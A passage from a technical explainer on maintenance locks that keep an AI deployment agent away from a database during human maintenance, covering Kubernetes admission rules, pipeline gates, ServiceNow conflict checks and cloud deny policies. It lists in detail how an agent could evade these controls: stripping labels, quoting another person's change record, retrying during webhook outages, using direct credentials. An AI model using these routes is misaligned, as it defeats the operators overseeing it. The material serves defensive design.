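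The API server sends the caller's groups but not their roles, so the constraint exempts `system:masters`, the group to which Kubernetes gives the `cluster-admin` role by default. Someone who gets that role without being in the group is exempt under Kyverno's policy but not under this constraint.

By default, Gatekeeper's webhook covers only creations and updates, so the constraint would not apply to deletions until an administrator added DELETE to the list of operations, according to Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior*. The constraint would look active and block edits, but anyone with permission to delete a protected Service could still do so. Kyverno's validating rules, by contrast, cover all four operations, including deletions, unless the policy names specific ones, according to a GitLab change request, *Make more use of CEL preconditions in Kyverno ClusterPolicies*.

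The template uses the newer Rego syntax, which has been optional since Gatekeeper 3.19. Templates can also contain rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language that Kubernetes uses. If a template's `code` list has rules in both languages, Gatekeeper evaluates only the CEL rules, according to Gatekeeper's *Constraint Templates*.

### Kyverno policies that stop working after an upgrade

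Kyverno's published policy for Services is a `ClusterPolicy`, a type that Kyverno is retiring. The replacement for rules of this kind, `ValidatingPolicy`, was introduced in April 2025 and uses CEL, according to Kyverno's *Overview*. Kyverno (2026) announced in August that version 1.19 would be the last to fully support `ClusterPolicy`, and scheduled version 1.20 for November.

Version 1.20 leaves old policies in the cluster but does not enforce them. After upgrading, a company could still see its policy and Dana's label, but neither would block changes. According to Kyverno, Helm, a common tool for installing software on Kubernetes, blocks the upgrade until an administrator accepts that old policies will not be enforced. A company that installs from plain configuration files gets only warnings. Administrators can check beforehand with the metric `kyverno_legacy_policies_total`, which counts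 the old policies in a cluster.

Many clusters probably still have Kyverno policies of the old type. Big Bang, a US Department of Defense software platform, still had them in its policy package in mid-2026, according to its *Complete Kyverno CEL policy migration, cutover, and legacy policy retirement*.

Kyverno's *Migrating to CEL Policies* instructs users to invert the logic when they rewrite a `deny` condition as a CEL expression in the new policy type, because the `deny` condition describes the requests to refuse and the CEL expression describes the requests to allow. An administrator who copied a lock's condition unchanged would allow changes to locked objects and refuse changes to all others.

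### Removing the label first

A rule that covers only deletions lets anyone who can edit an object remove its label and then delete the object. If the rule also covers all updates, the agent cannot remove the label, but Dana cannot edit the database either. The rule can instead refuse only updates that change or remove the label. Kyverno's *Restrict node label changes* does this for a label named `foo` on nodes, the machines that make up a cluster. It compares the old and new versions of the node and refuses the update if the label's value has changed or the label is missing. A companion policy, Kyverno's *Restrict node label creation in CEL expressions*, stops people from adding the label.

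Those policies leave the rest of the object open to editing, so the agent could still change the memory setting of orders-db. They also exempt nobody, which means Dana could never take the label off. A maintenance lock needs to refuse everyone's changes except the lock holder's, and for that it has to read `userInfo`. In Kyverno's current format, the rule could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: policies.kyverno.io/v1
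kind: ValidatingPolicy
metadata:
  name: maintenance-lock
spec:
  validationActions: [Deny]
  evaluation:
    background:
      enabled: false
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
      - apiGroups: ["postgresql.cnpg.io"]
        apiVersions: ["v1"]
        resources: ["clusters"]
        operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
      - apiGroups: [""]
        apiVersions: ["v1"]
        resources: ["persistentvolumeclaims"]
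        operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
  variables:
    - name: labelled
      expression: >-
        [oldObject, object].exists(o,
        o != null && o.metadata.?labels["maintenance"].hasValue())
    - name: exempt
      expression: >-
        "db-maintenance" in request.userInfo.groups ||
        request.userInfo.username ==
        "system:serviceaccount:cnpg-system:cnpg-manager"
  validations:
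    - expression: "!variables.labelled || variables.exempt"
      message: "Under maintenance. Contact the owner of the change record."
```

The policy covers CloudNativePG databases (called "clusters" in CloudNativePG) and persistent volume claims, which applications use to hold their disks. `labelled` is true if the object has a maintenance label before or after the change, whatever the label's value. So only Dana's group and the CloudNativePG operator's own account can add, overwrite or remove the label on an existing object, or change anything else on a labelled object.

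The operator needs its exemption because controllers edit objects too. Another GitLab change request, *use CEL for the prevent-mgmt-cluster-delete Kyverno policies*, fixed a Kyverno rule that was meant to prevent the deletion of one important object but under some conditions also blocked updates by the object's controller. It added a filter that sends only deletions to Kyverno. A maintenance lock can't use that filter because it has to cover updates, so it must list the controllers it lets through.

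KEP-492 uses the same test for `objectSelector`, a webhook setting that makes the API server filter requests by label. The API server calls the webhook if either the old or the new version of the object matches the selector. An update that removes the maintenance label still reaches the webhook, because the old version has the label.

The proposal warns administrators to use the selector only for opt-in rules, since users may otherwise set labels to skip the webhook. A maintenance lock is opt-in because an object without the label needs no lock. An opt-out rule is riskier, such as a webhook that checks everything except objects labelled `skip-checks`. The update that adds `skip-checks` would still reach the webhook because the old version lacks the label. If the webhook allowed that update, both the old and new versions would have the label on the next one, and the API server would not call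 the webhook.

The lock also needs an emergency override for when Dana is unreachable. The Kubernetes documentation gives an example, suitable for webhooks in general, of a condition that skips the webhook if the caller has permission to perform an invented action, "breakglass", on it. Administrators can grant this permission to a named authority through an ordinary role. Holders of `cluster-admin` already have it because their role allows every action.

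Kyverno can also make the lock expire. Version 1.17 added a function that returns the current time, and CNCF's *Announcing Kyverno 1.17* (2026) suggests using it for "maintenance window" policies. Dana could write the end time in an annotation and the policy could compare it with the current time, which AWS's date conditions do not allow. If CHG-1042 overran, Dana could extend the lock by editing the annotation, without asking an administrator to change the policy.

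### Cascading deletion and the locks built against it

The label locks that Kubernetes projects have released mostly cover deletion alone, and the reason is cascading deletion. When somebody deletes an object, Kubernetes normally also deletes the objects it owns. Wang, in *Newly Released OpenKruise v0.9.0*, describes three cases:

- Deleting a namespace deletes everything in it.
- Deleting a workload, such as the object that runs an application, deletes its pods.
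- Deleting a custom resource definition, which adds a new type of object to a cluster, deletes every object of that type. For CloudNativePG's definition, that means every database the operator runs.

Alibaba used a protection against such accidents in its own clusters and released it in May 2021 as part of OpenKruise, an open-source set of Kubernetes controllers. Once an administrator turns the feature on, users can protect an object by setting its `policy.kruise.io/delete-protection` label to "Always" or "Cascading". "Always" blocks deletion until somebody removes the label, while "Cascading" blocks it only while the object still has others under it. According to OpenKruise's *Deletion Protection*, "Cascading" allows deletion of a namespace if it has no active pods, a custom resource definition if no objects of its type exist, and a workload if it is set to run zero copies.

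"Cascading" protection ends automatically once an object is empty, because the object no longer needs it. It isn't a maintenance lock, since an agent with the right permissions could scale a workload to zero replicas and then delete it.

A label on a parent object may not protect its children. If Dana labels only the orders-db object, the rule blocks requests to delete that object and so prevents a cascade from it. But a request to delete the disk targets the volume claim, which has its own labels. A cascade can also start higher up, with a request to delete the namespace. For that request, the rule checks only the namespace, which has no maintenance label.

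*Resource Deletion Protection*, from Karmada, a project for running applications across several clusters, covers deleting an unprotected namespace that contains protected objects. The deletion fails, but it may still do a lot of damage because Kubernetes empties a namespace object by object. The labelled database could survive while its unlabelled pods and stored passwords disappear. Dana's namespace therefore needs a lock too, and so does CloudNativePG's resource definition.

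Karmada's protection is on by default and applies to every type of object. It blocks deletions even with the `--force` option. However, anyone who can edit the object can remove the label with one command, and the refusal message includes advice to do so. That message may well stop a person who was about to delete the wrong thing, but an AI agent trying to finish a task could treat it as the next instruction.

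Giant Swarm, a company that manages Kubernetes clusters for others, uses Kyverno to block deletion of objects labelled `giantswarm.io/prevent-deletion`. Giant Swarm's *Prevent accidental deletion of resources* says the label's value does not matter, so an object labelled "false" is also protected. The policy covers only listed types of object, including namespaces and stored passwords but not volume claims, though customers can extend the list. Giant Swarm warns that each label protects only the object it is attached to, not a hierarchy of objects. To protect a whole cluster, it recommends a setting that adds the label to several related objects at once. In July 2026, its documentation still showed the policy as a `ClusterPolicy`.

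### When the webhook fails

A webhook is a program on a network, so it can crash, hang or become unreachable. The `failurePolicy` setting determines whether the API server then rejects the request ("Fail", the default) or lets it through ("Ignore"). The API server waits up to 10 seconds for an answer unless the administrator sets another limit, from 1 to 30 seconds.

Gatekeeper sets its main webhook to "Ignore" by default because its developers cannot know how reliable a given cluster is. A lock that uses this default therefore allows requests when the webhook is down, so an agent that retried a refused deletion every minute would succeed during the first outage. Gatekeeper normally compensates with an audit that finds forbidden objects afterwards, but the audit cannot detect a deletion because the object no longer exists.

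Failing closed can prevent a cluster from recovering. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* describes a cluster that has lost all its nodes, including those running Gatekeeper's webhook. Adding a node requires the webhook's approval, but the webhook can't restart until there is a node. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes similar loops, including two webhooks that check each other's pods and so can't restart if both fail together.

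iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a Kubernetes course, teaches a chain of causes that it generalises from an incident at the consultancy Jetstack. The program behind a webhook becomes unreachable, for instance because its node restarts. The webhook fails closed, so the API server rejects every change it covers. It covers almost everything, including the namespaces that people need for the repair.

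Styra's *Fail Open Mitigation* concludes that webhooks covering all resources should not fail closed. Another remedy is to narrow the coverage, as OpenKruise does by using `objectSelector` so that the API server calls its deletion webhook only for objects with the protection label. If OpenKruise goes down, people temporarily can't delete those objects, but everything else works as usual. A maintenance lock should do the same, because few objects are under maintenance at any time. In Kyverno, putting the label test in the policy's `matchConditions` field should have this effect, because the API server can evaluate those conditions before it calls Kyverno. Without such a filter, an outage would stop every update to a volume claim, and new applications could not get their disks.

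Exempting some namespaces also limits the harm. The Kubernetes project advises against covering `kube-system`, which holds the cluster's own components, and recommends excluding the namespace where the webhook runs. The webhook doesn't enforce maintenance labels in exempt namespaces. Gatekeeper lets administrators exempt a namespace by adding a label to it. A second webhook, which fails closed, controls the use of that label, because otherwise anyone with permission to label a namespace could switch off all of Gatekeeper's rules there.

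If a webhook blocks a cluster, Gatekeeper's *Emergency Recovery* tells administrators to delete the webhook's configuration. This always works because Kubernetes does not send webhooks any changes to webhook configurations. Deleting the configuration also removes every Gatekeeper check at once, so the company must reserve that permission for a few people. Protecting the rules themselves became easier after 2022, when Kubernetes began to evaluate some rules inside the API server.

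### The orders-db example on Kubernetes

The company installs the maintenance policy, sets it to fail closed and filters it by label. Dana adds the label, with the value CHG-1042, to both the orders-db object and its volume claim, because CloudNativePG does not copy labels to the claim by default. Before starting, Dana sends test requests under the agent's identity using Kubernetes' dry-run option, which runs the admission checks without saving anything.

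When the agent tries to edit the memory setting, the API server authenticates it, confirms that its role allows the update and calls Kyverno. Kyverno finds the label and determines that the agent is not exempt, so the API server refuses the edit. The agent then tries to remove the label and is refused again. Its request to delete the volume claim also fails. Dana still needs the AWS tag because a request sent directly to AWS to delete the disk doesn't go through Kubernetes.

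The release goes through because the pipeline updates the application's own object, which has no maintenance label and is not a type the policy covers. If Dana labelled that object and the company added its type to the policy, the API server would reject the release, but only at the last step. By then the pipeline might already have altered the tables in orders-db to suit the new version.

Some requests that affect the database also bypass the label check. If the agent opens a command line in one of the database's pods, the webhook would receive only the connection options, which have no labels. The agent could then run any command that the pod's database account allows. It could also delete a pod that has no label, which restarts that copy of the database. A rule for a type of object does not cover its "scale" requests unless the policy lists them separately, and those requests contain only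 the number of copies, not the original object's labels. RBAC treats opening a command line and scaling as separate permissions, so the company can withhold both from the agent.

Dana can keep working while the label is on, because the policy exempts the `db-maintenance` group. As on AWS, anyone else in that group can edit the database or remove the label without telling Dana. A stricter policy could compare the caller's username with Dana's, stored in an annotation. The company would then need its emergency override whenever Dana went home and left the label on.

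## From 2018: Deployment pipelines that stop for change records and freezes

A gate is a point where a deployment pipeline waits until some condition is true, such as a change record reaching a certain state. It can stop the agent's release before the pipeline touches orders-db, which is earlier than Kubernetes does. Microsoft launched its pipeline service, Azure Pipelines, in September 2018. Four months later, *Include ServiceNow Change Management in Azure Pipelines* (Bansal, 2019) announced a gate that connects the service to ServiceNow, where many large companies keep their change records. The gate creates a change record before the production stage starts and holds the pipeline until people have approved the change.

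That gate does not protect Dana's work, because the agent's release would get its own record, say CHG-1041. A manager might well approve it, and the pipeline would go ahead while Dana was working on the database.

### Approval rules and conflict rules

An approval rule requires a deployment to have its own approved change record, while a conflict rule blocks the deployment if somebody else has an open record on the same system. Both make a pipeline check ServiceNow, so a company with an approval rule can easily believe it has a conflict rule too. Only a conflict rule makes CHG-1042 a maintenance lock, with the record's open status as the label.

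Microsoft's *Integrate Azure Pipelines with ServiceNow change management* describes a gate that holds the pipeline until the change record reaches a state the administrator has chosen, such as "Implement". The administrator can also use an expression instead of a single state. Microsoft's example accepts any record whose state is "New" and whose risk is "Low", so the gate would pass low-risk releases that nobody had approved.

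The gate can use an existing change record instead of creating one. If the agent can choose the record number, it could enter CHG-1042, and the gate would open because Dana's record is approved and in the Implement state.

A conflict rule has to search for other people's records. In outline:

```text
Block the deployment if there is a change record R where
    R.state is "Implement"
    and R.system is one of the systems the deployment affects
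    and not (R.number is the deployment's own change number
             and R.assignee started the deployment)
```

The last condition lets Dana deploy as part of CHG-1042. It checks the assignee as well as the number because the agent could otherwise get past this rule too by quoting Dana's record.

### Matching a deployment to a system

The hard part of the rule is identifying "the systems the deployment affects". A pipeline has information about which code it is releasing and where, but it can't check whether the application writes to orders-db unless somebody has recorded that dependency.

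ServiceNow keeps such facts in configuration items, which are records of components such as applications, servers and databases, with links between parents and children. CHG-1042 would list orders-db as its configuration item, and CHG-1041 would list the application. A rule has to follow the link between these two items to detect the conflict, because matching only identical items would miss it. In Microsoft's gate the configuration item is optional, so a release can have a valid, approved record that lists no system. A careful conflict rule would block such a release.

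ServiceNow can do part of this comparison itself. ServiceNow's *Conflict detection* lists the conflicts that it reports:

- Another change is already scheduled at that time for the same item, or for its parent or child.
- The item, or its parent or child, is in a blackout window.
- The item, or its parent or child, is outside its maintenance window.
- The person assigned to the item is already scheduled for other work at that time.

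According to ServiceNow's *Detect change conflicts*, administrators can set several of these checks separately, including one for effects on related application services. If the company leaves out the checks on parents and children, ServiceNow may not detect a conflict between CHG-1041 and CHG-1042.

A blackout window is a time when people should not schedule normal changes, and a maintenance window is a time when they should. ServiceNow's *Create blackout and maintenance schedules in Change Management* gives a year-end code freeze as an example of a blackout. A change freeze is a period in which a company forbids changes except by named exception. The terms could mislead Dana. A maintenance window on orders-db from 20:00 to 23:00 would invite everybody to schedule changes in those hours, including the agent's release. A blackout window would warn others not to, but ServiceNow would then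 report CHG-1042 as a conflict too.

Conflict detection also uses planned dates, so it misses the overlap if CHG-1042 is due to end at 23:00 but is still running when a release starts at 23:15 as planned. ServiceNow can run detection at set intervals or whenever someone updates a change record, so a result may be out of date by the time a pipeline reads it.

A conflict in ServiceNow normally produces only a warning. ServiceNow's *Configure conflict analysis properties* describes a message that appears when the software finds one. SimonMorris, a ServiceNow employee, described the feature as a way for change managers to spot potential problems before they authorise a change. *HOWTO*, a hospital group's guide to maintenance schedules, advises staff to discuss a conflict with the item's owner and adds: "ServiceNow does not prevent you from moving forward with your Change." ServiceNow's newer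 *Configure schedules for Simplified Change Management*, updated in May 2026, uses stricter wording. It says blackout schedules "block changes", but they do so by feeding conflict detection and approval routing, neither of which stops a pipeline that never queries ServiceNow.

### Azure Pipelines

In Azure, an administrator adds a check to a resource that pipelines use, such as an environment (a named destination for releases) or a service connection (stored credentials for another service). Every check on every resource in a stage must pass before the stage starts. The checks are stored outside the pipeline's own file, and Microsoft's *Define approvals and checks* points out that people who edit the file cannot change them. An agent with permission to rewrite the pipeline therefore can't remove a check by editing the file.

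The ServiceNow check covers approval. For a conflict rule, the company can write a small program that searches for open records and have Azure call it through a check called "Invoke REST API". The program evaluates the rule, and Azure acts as the enforcement point. If the program does not approve the stage before the check times out, Azure does not start it, though people can retry the stage later.

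A setting called "time between evaluations" determines how old the program's answer can be. If it is zero, the answer is final. Otherwise a pass is valid for that interval, and Azure calls the program again if other checks are still pending when the interval ends. Microsoft's *Updates to Approvals and Checks* (2023) limits such a check to ten tries. For a release that had to wait out Dana's three hours, Azure could therefore call the program only once every 18 minutes, and a pass could be nearly 18 minutes old when the stage began.

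The built-in ServiceNow check has a bigger gap because its result is final. If it passes at 17:00 and a manager gives a separate approval at 20:10, Azure starts the stage without checking ServiceNow again.

An administrator of the protected resource can bypass approvals and REST API checks, and Azure shows who did it. Microsoft does not list the ServiceNow check among those that can be bypassed, but an administrator can disable a check altogether.

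### GitHub Actions

GitHub also attaches rules to environments. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, its built-in rules can require approval from one of up to six people or teams, or delay a job by up to 30 days. Neither is linked to a change record. A company needs a custom rule to add that link, and GitHub still labels custom rules a public preview.

When a job reaches an environment with a custom rule, GitHub sends a description of the deployment to an external program, which answers "approved" or "rejected". According to GitHub's *Creating custom deployment protection rules*, the program can use any logic, so it could search for open records on orders-db. ServiceNow is one of the partners that offer a ready-made rule. GitHub waits up to 30 days for an answer and then fails the job, so releases do not go through if the program crashes.

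Overriding the rule is much easier. GitHub (2023) introduced a "break glass" option, on by default, that lets administrators bypass every rule on an environment and run waiting jobs. The administrator selects the environments, writes a comment and confirms, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. This leaves a record, but an agent running with a repository administrator's credentials may be able to bypass the rules itself. A company can turn the option off for an environment, and probably should for one that holds orders-db.

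### Argo CD

Argo CD keeps a Kubernetes cluster in line with configuration files stored in Git, and applying those files is called a sync. Its sync windows are scheduled periods of a set length that allow or deny syncs. Argo CD checks these windows against a clock itself, without waiting for an outside program.

An application with "allow" windows can sync only while one of them is active, and an active "deny" window overrides them all, according to Argo CD's *Sync Windows*. A window can select applications by name, namespace or cluster, and by default one match is enough. An administrator who wanted to freeze only Dana's application on the production cluster, and entered both in a deny window, would freeze everything on the cluster.

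A sync window has no link to CHG-1042, so a person or script has to create a deny window when Dana starts, then remove it when she finishes or extend it if the work takes longer than planned. Anyone who can edit the Argo CD project can change the window. Each window also has an option that allows manual syncs while it is active. This suits a company that only wants to stop automatic syncs, but it would let the agent through if the agent has permission to sync manually.

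In a request on Red Hat's issue tracker, a customer that often freezes applications for maintenance complained that sync windows have no history of who changed them and when. Without that history, Dana could not tell who had ended a freeze early.

### AWS Change Calendar

Change Calendar is part of AWS Systems Manager, a service that runs scripted procedures called runbooks. A calendar is either open or closed by default, and events switch it to the opposite state, according to AWS's *Amazon Systems Manager Change Calendar*. Dana could add an event for CHG-1042 to a calendar that is open by default, which would close it until the event ended.

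A runbook follows the calendar only if its author adds a step that checks it. Based on the sample in AWS's *Adding Change Calendar dependencies to Automation runbooks*, a step for orders-db could look like this:

```yaml
- name: CheckCalendar
  action: aws:assertAwsResourceProperty
  nextStep: DeployRelease
  inputs:
    DesiredValues:
      - OPEN
    PropertySelector: "$.State"
    CalendarNames:
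      - arn:aws:ssm:eu-west-1:123456789012:document/OrdersDb
    Api: GetCalendarState
    Service: ssm
```

`GetCalendarState` fetches the calendar's current state, and the runbook continues to `DeployRelease` only if that state is OPEN. The step can name several calendars, such as one for the database and one for the whole company. According to AWS's *GetCalendarState*, the result is then OPEN only if all of them are open.

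A different action, `aws:waitForAwsResourceProperty`, waits for the calendar to open. It times out after one hour by default, which is too short for Dana's three hours. When a step times out, the runbook normally aborts, but its author can have it continue at another step instead, according to AWS's *Handling timeouts in runbooks*. If that step were the deployment, the check would fail open.

The check has no separate override button, but anyone who can edit the calendar or the runbook can get past it, as can anyone allowed to run a different runbook that lacks the check. AWS's change-approval service, Change Manager, could use the same calendars, but AWS closed it to new customers on 7 November 2025.

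### GitLab's advisory freeze

GitLab introduced deploy freezes in version 13.0, in 2020. A project maintainer enters a start and an end, and by default GitLab does nothing during that period except set a variable named `CI_DEPLOY_FREEZE`. GitLab's *Deployment safety* nevertheless describes a freeze as a period in which "no deployment can be executed".

GitLab's *Releases* shows how to make a job obey the variable. A minimal version is:

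```yaml
deploy_to_production:
  script: deploy_to_prod.sh
  environment: production
  rules:
    - if: $CI_DEPLOY_FREEZE
      when: never
    - when: on_success
```

Without the `rules` section, the job deploys even during a freeze. The freeze is therefore a maintenance label, and each job's author decides whether to obey it. A misspelled variable name is enough to make a job deploy during a freeze. GitLab's original proposal, *Set a deploy freeze from the API*, calls the variable `CI_DEPLOY_FREEZE`, but its sample job tests for `CI_ENVIRONMENT_FROZEN`. A job copied from that sample would have deployed during every freeze.

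The check can also come too early. GitLab first set the variable when a job ran, after it had evaluated the rules, so the rules couldn't use it. GitLab's *Move CI_DEPLOY_FREEZE variable calculation to pipeline* fixed this by setting the variable when GitLab creates the pipeline. One user then found that an engineer could still deploy during a freeze from a pipeline created before it. This was common for the user's team because they ran long tests between environments, according to GitLab's *Dynamically apply deploy freezes to existing pipelines*.

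GitLab's own engineers use something closer to what Dana needs. Runway, the company's internal deployment platform, has a "Production Change Lock" that covers a whole department during events such as major holidays, and a separate freeze for a single service. According to GitLab's *Production Change Lock*, the separate freeze is meant to stop automation from overwriting a manual rollback.

### When the gate passes before the maintenance starts

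Even a correct conflict rule can miss Dana's work if the rule runs too early. Suppose the company has both rules in Azure, and Dana's CHG-1042 is urgent, unscheduled work.

| Time | Pipeline | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| 19:50 | The agent starts the release, and the gate creates CHG-1041. | |
| 19:52 | A manager approves CHG-1041. The conflict check finds no open record on orders-db, and the gate passes. | |
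| 19:53 | The stage starts with a series of tests. | |
| 20:00 | The tests are still running. | Dana opens CHG-1042, moves it to "Implement" and labels orders-db. |
| 20:06 | The deployment job alters the tables in orders-db. | Dana is halfway through the work. |

Nothing malfunctioned. The answer was correct at 19:52 and wrong at 20:06, and the pipeline asked only once. Programmers call this a check-then-act race.

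The remedy is to run the conflict check again in the deployment job, immediately before the job alters the tables. At 20:06 the check would find CHG-1042 and end the job with an error, leaving the tables unchanged. It would still miss CHG-1042 if the record opened between the check and the alteration, but that gap would shrink from 14 minutes to perhaps a second.

The check should come before the first step that is hard to undo. If the job altered the tables, checked again and then stopped, the old version of the application would be running on tables meant for the new one. The check should also fail closed. ServiceNow's pipeline integration, for example, aborts a pipeline by default when it cannot retrieve the pipeline's data, according to *Change request creation with DevOps data retrieval errors*. Customers can now choose to have it create the change record anyway.

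Unlike an Azure check, this second check is part of the pipeline's code, so anyone who can edit the code can delete the check. To prevent this on Azure, the company can put the second check in an approved template and turn on the "required template" check, which fails any pipeline not built on such a template. On GitLab, the company can keep the pipeline's configuration in a separate project that the agent cannot edit.

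If Dana had scheduled CHG-1042 that afternoon, ServiceNow could have reported the overlap with CHG-1041 before 19:52. CHG-1041 would also have needed planned dates, which Microsoft's gate treats as optional. AWS's `GetCalendarState` returns the time of the calendar's next change, so a runbook could block a 20-minute deployment from starting eight minutes before the calendar closes.

The gap closes completely only if Dana and the pipeline use the same lock. GitLab has a `resource_group` setting that lets only one job in a named group run at a time, and Azure has an "exclusive lock" check with a similar purpose. Both are meant to keep two deployments apart, but Dana could also start a job in the group `orders-db` that just runs until the maintenance is over. Any release in the same group would wait for that job, and the job would wait for any release already in progress. This works only if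 every job that touches the database is in the group and GitLab's time limit for jobs is longer than the maintenance.

When a freeze begins during a release, Argo CD administrators have two options, both with risks. A deny window normally blocks a sync that has already started, which may leave the release half applied. The `syncOverrun` option lets the sync finish, but that may happen in the middle of Dana's work. Dana should therefore check for running deployments before starting work on the database.

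### Changes that bypass the pipeline

A gate controls only the pipeline it belongs to. If the agent has its own credentials for the Kubernetes cluster, it can install the new release directly, without sending a request that Azure or ServiceNow could refuse. Argo CD's sync windows likewise block only changes applied by Argo CD. A written freeze is even weaker, as the Replit incident showed in 2025.

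The company can make the gate unavoidable by keeping the production credentials behind it. In GitHub, a job receives the secrets stored in an environment only if it names that environment and, where approval is required, only after a reviewer has approved the job. An agent could leave out the environment's name to avoid the rules, but the job would not receive the production credentials. In Azure, a check on the service connection has much the same effect, since the service connection holds the credentials.

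This arrangement fails if a copy of the credentials exists elsewhere. Maintainers of a GitLab project can read its production secrets, so GitLab suggests deploying from a separate project with fewer members. GitHub warns that jobs on a company's own machines do not run in isolated containers, even when they use environments. A later job on the same machine might find credentials that a gated job left behind.

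Many companies could not remove everyone's direct access, because engineers need it when the pipeline is broken, but they can remove the agent's. For the people who keep direct access, the lock has to be on the resource, through AWS tags or Kubernetes admission rules. The pipeline gate then serves mainly to stop releases early.

### What approvals and freezes cost

The best-known evidence against heavy approval processes comes from DORA, a research group at Google that surveys software teams. Its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps Report* compared teams by how often they deployed, how long a change took to reach production, how quickly they recovered from failures and how many of their changes failed. Respondents who needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated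 with fewer failed changes.

That is a correlation in people's answers about their own workplaces. Companies with fragile systems may add approvals because their changes keep failing. The measure is also partly circular, because waiting for a board lengthens the time to production, which helps determine which group a team is in. The result about failed changes doesn't have this circularity, so it is stronger evidence. In 2023, DORA reported that teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher delivery performance. This fits its advice to have colleagues review changes instead of a board, but the finding has the same limits.

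None of this is evidence against a conflict rule. DORA asked about approvals that apply to every change, whereas CHG-1042 delays only releases that affect one database, for one evening.

Company-wide freezes are more disruptive, and Meta has looked for a way to hold back only the risky changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), by Abreu and colleagues at Meta, describes models that score each code change by how likely it is to cause a severe fault for users. The team trained them on past changes that had caused such faults. Meta can then stop the highest-scoring changes and let the rest through, with a stricter threshold at more sensitive times. Stopping changes at random would catch the same share of faults as the share of changes stopped, so a model has to catch a larger share than the one in the middle column of this table.

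| Sensitivity of the period | Changes stopped | Severe faults caught by a simple statistical model | Severe faults caught by the best language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend | 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| Medium | 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| High | 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

The scores are informative, but at the weekend setting about three-quarters of the severe faults would still get through. Catching nearly all of them would mean stopping half of all changes. Meta reported in 2025 that, during one sensitive period, the scores had let engineers release more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have held back, with little effect on users.

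A score like this could replace much of a year-end freeze, but not Dana's lock, because it estimates how dangerous a change is in general. The agent's release might be small, well tested and similar to hundreds that caused no trouble, but it would still ruin the maintenance if it altered the tables at 20:06.

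## From 2021: Google Cloud and Azure control who may mark a resource

The company needs a lock on orders-db itself to protect it from an agent with direct access, and that lock is only as reliable as the company's control over the label. On AWS, the company has to write its own rule to protect the tag. Google Cloud and Azure each offer a mark that is a separate object with its own permissions, so an agent can have permission to edit orders-db but not to unmark it.

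### Labels and tags on Google Cloud

Google Cloud has both labels and tags, but only tags can control access. A label is metadata on a resource, much like an AWS tag. According to Google Cloud's *Tags overview*, users can remove a label at any time, and access policies cannot refer to it. The permission needed to change a label varies by service but is often the permission to edit the resource.

A Google tag consists of a key such as `maintenance`, a value such as `on`, and a binding that connects the value to a resource. An administrator defines the key and value in advance. Dana marks orders-db by creating a binding and unmarks it by deleting the binding. Both steps require the Tag User role on the tag value and on the resource, according to Google Cloud's *Creating and managing tags*.

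Suppose orders-db runs on Cloud SQL, Google's managed database service. Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL roles and permissions* shows that an agent with the Cloud SQL Editor role could change the database's settings but not its tags. The broader Editor role, which covers a whole project, would let the agent delete the database but not detach the tag. The Cloud SQL Admin role includes permission to tag the database, but the agent would also need permission on the tag value.

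The agent can't overwrite the tag either. A resource can have only one value for each key, so nobody can attach `maintenance: off` directly to orders-db while `maintenance: on` is attached to it. On AWS, the new value would replace the old one.

Using change records as tag values is inconvenient because an administrator would have to create the value CHG-1042 before Dana could use it, and each key can have at most 1,000 values. Locking with the fixed value `on` and writing CHG-1042 in a label is simpler. If the agent changed that label, people would lose the reference to Dana's work, but the resource would stay locked.

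### A deny policy for the maintenance tag

The tag has no effect on the agent until an administrator writes a deny policy that refers to it. The sample policy in Google Cloud's *Deny policies* has a creation date of September 2021, and Subramanian and Ramadurai (2022), in *Best practices for defining and enforcing policies across your Google Cloud environment*, presented the feature at a Google security conference the following May. Adapted to orders-db, a policy could look like this:

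```json
{
  "displayName": "Only the maintenance group changes tagged databases",
  "rules": [{
    "denyRule": {
      "deniedPrincipals": ["principalSet://goog/public:all"],
      "exceptionPrincipals": [
        "principalSet://goog/group/db-maintenance@example.com"
      ],
      "deniedPermissions": [
        "cloudsql.googleapis.com/instances.update",
        "cloudsql.googleapis.com/instances.restart",
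        "cloudsql.googleapis.com/instances.restoreBackup",
        "cloudsql.googleapis.com/instances.delete"
      ],
      "denialCondition": {
        "title": "Only during maintenance",
        "expression": "resource.matchTag('123456789012/maintenance', 'on')"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

On resources with the tag, the rule denies four permissions to everyone except members of Dana's group. The long number is the company's organization ID. As on AWS, a denial overrides anything the agent's roles allow, and Dana still needs a role that allows the work.

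If Google cannot evaluate the condition, it denies the request. But a missing tag makes the condition false, so the request goes through.

Unlike on AWS, Dana cannot give the lock an end time, because conditions in deny policies can test only tags. The lock lasts until somebody detaches the tag or changes the policy.

A condition can identify a tag by name, as above, or by a permanent ID. Google Cloud's *Tags and conditional access* suggests using IDs, because someone might delete a tag and create another with the same name but a different meaning. That advice is about policies that grant access. Names are probably safer for a maintenance lock, because if an administrator deleted and recreated the `maintenance` key, a rule with the old ID would no longer match anything and the lock would stop working.

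Administrators need to choose the list of permissions as carefully as the condition. Cloud SQL has more than 50 permissions, including separate ones for deleting a database inside an instance (Cloud SQL's term for a database server) and for changing the instance's users. For some services, an administrator can deny a whole group of permissions with a wildcard, which also covers permissions that Google adds later, and then make exceptions for reading.

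Of the roughly 12,000 permissions that Google Cloud customers could grant in late 2025, they could deny only about 5,000, according to Sonrai Security, a cloud security company. Google has been making more permissions deniable, but administrators should still check that each permission in the lock is on its current list.

Sonrai Security also found that a refused permission looks the same in Google's logs whether a deny policy blocked it or the caller never had it. An engineer who reads the log might therefore give the agent a more powerful role. The role would change nothing while the tag was on, but the agent would still have it after Dana finished.

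The company must also protect the policy. According to Google Cloud's *Deny access to resources*, people who manage deny policies need a role on the whole organization, and the agent should not have such a role.

### Inheritance from folders and projects

In Google Cloud, an organization contains folders, folders contain projects, and projects contain resources such as databases and disks. An administrator can attach a deny policy to an organization, folder or project, and the policy applies to everything inside it. Administrators can't attach a deny policy to a single database, so they must use a tag condition to limit which resources the policy affects.

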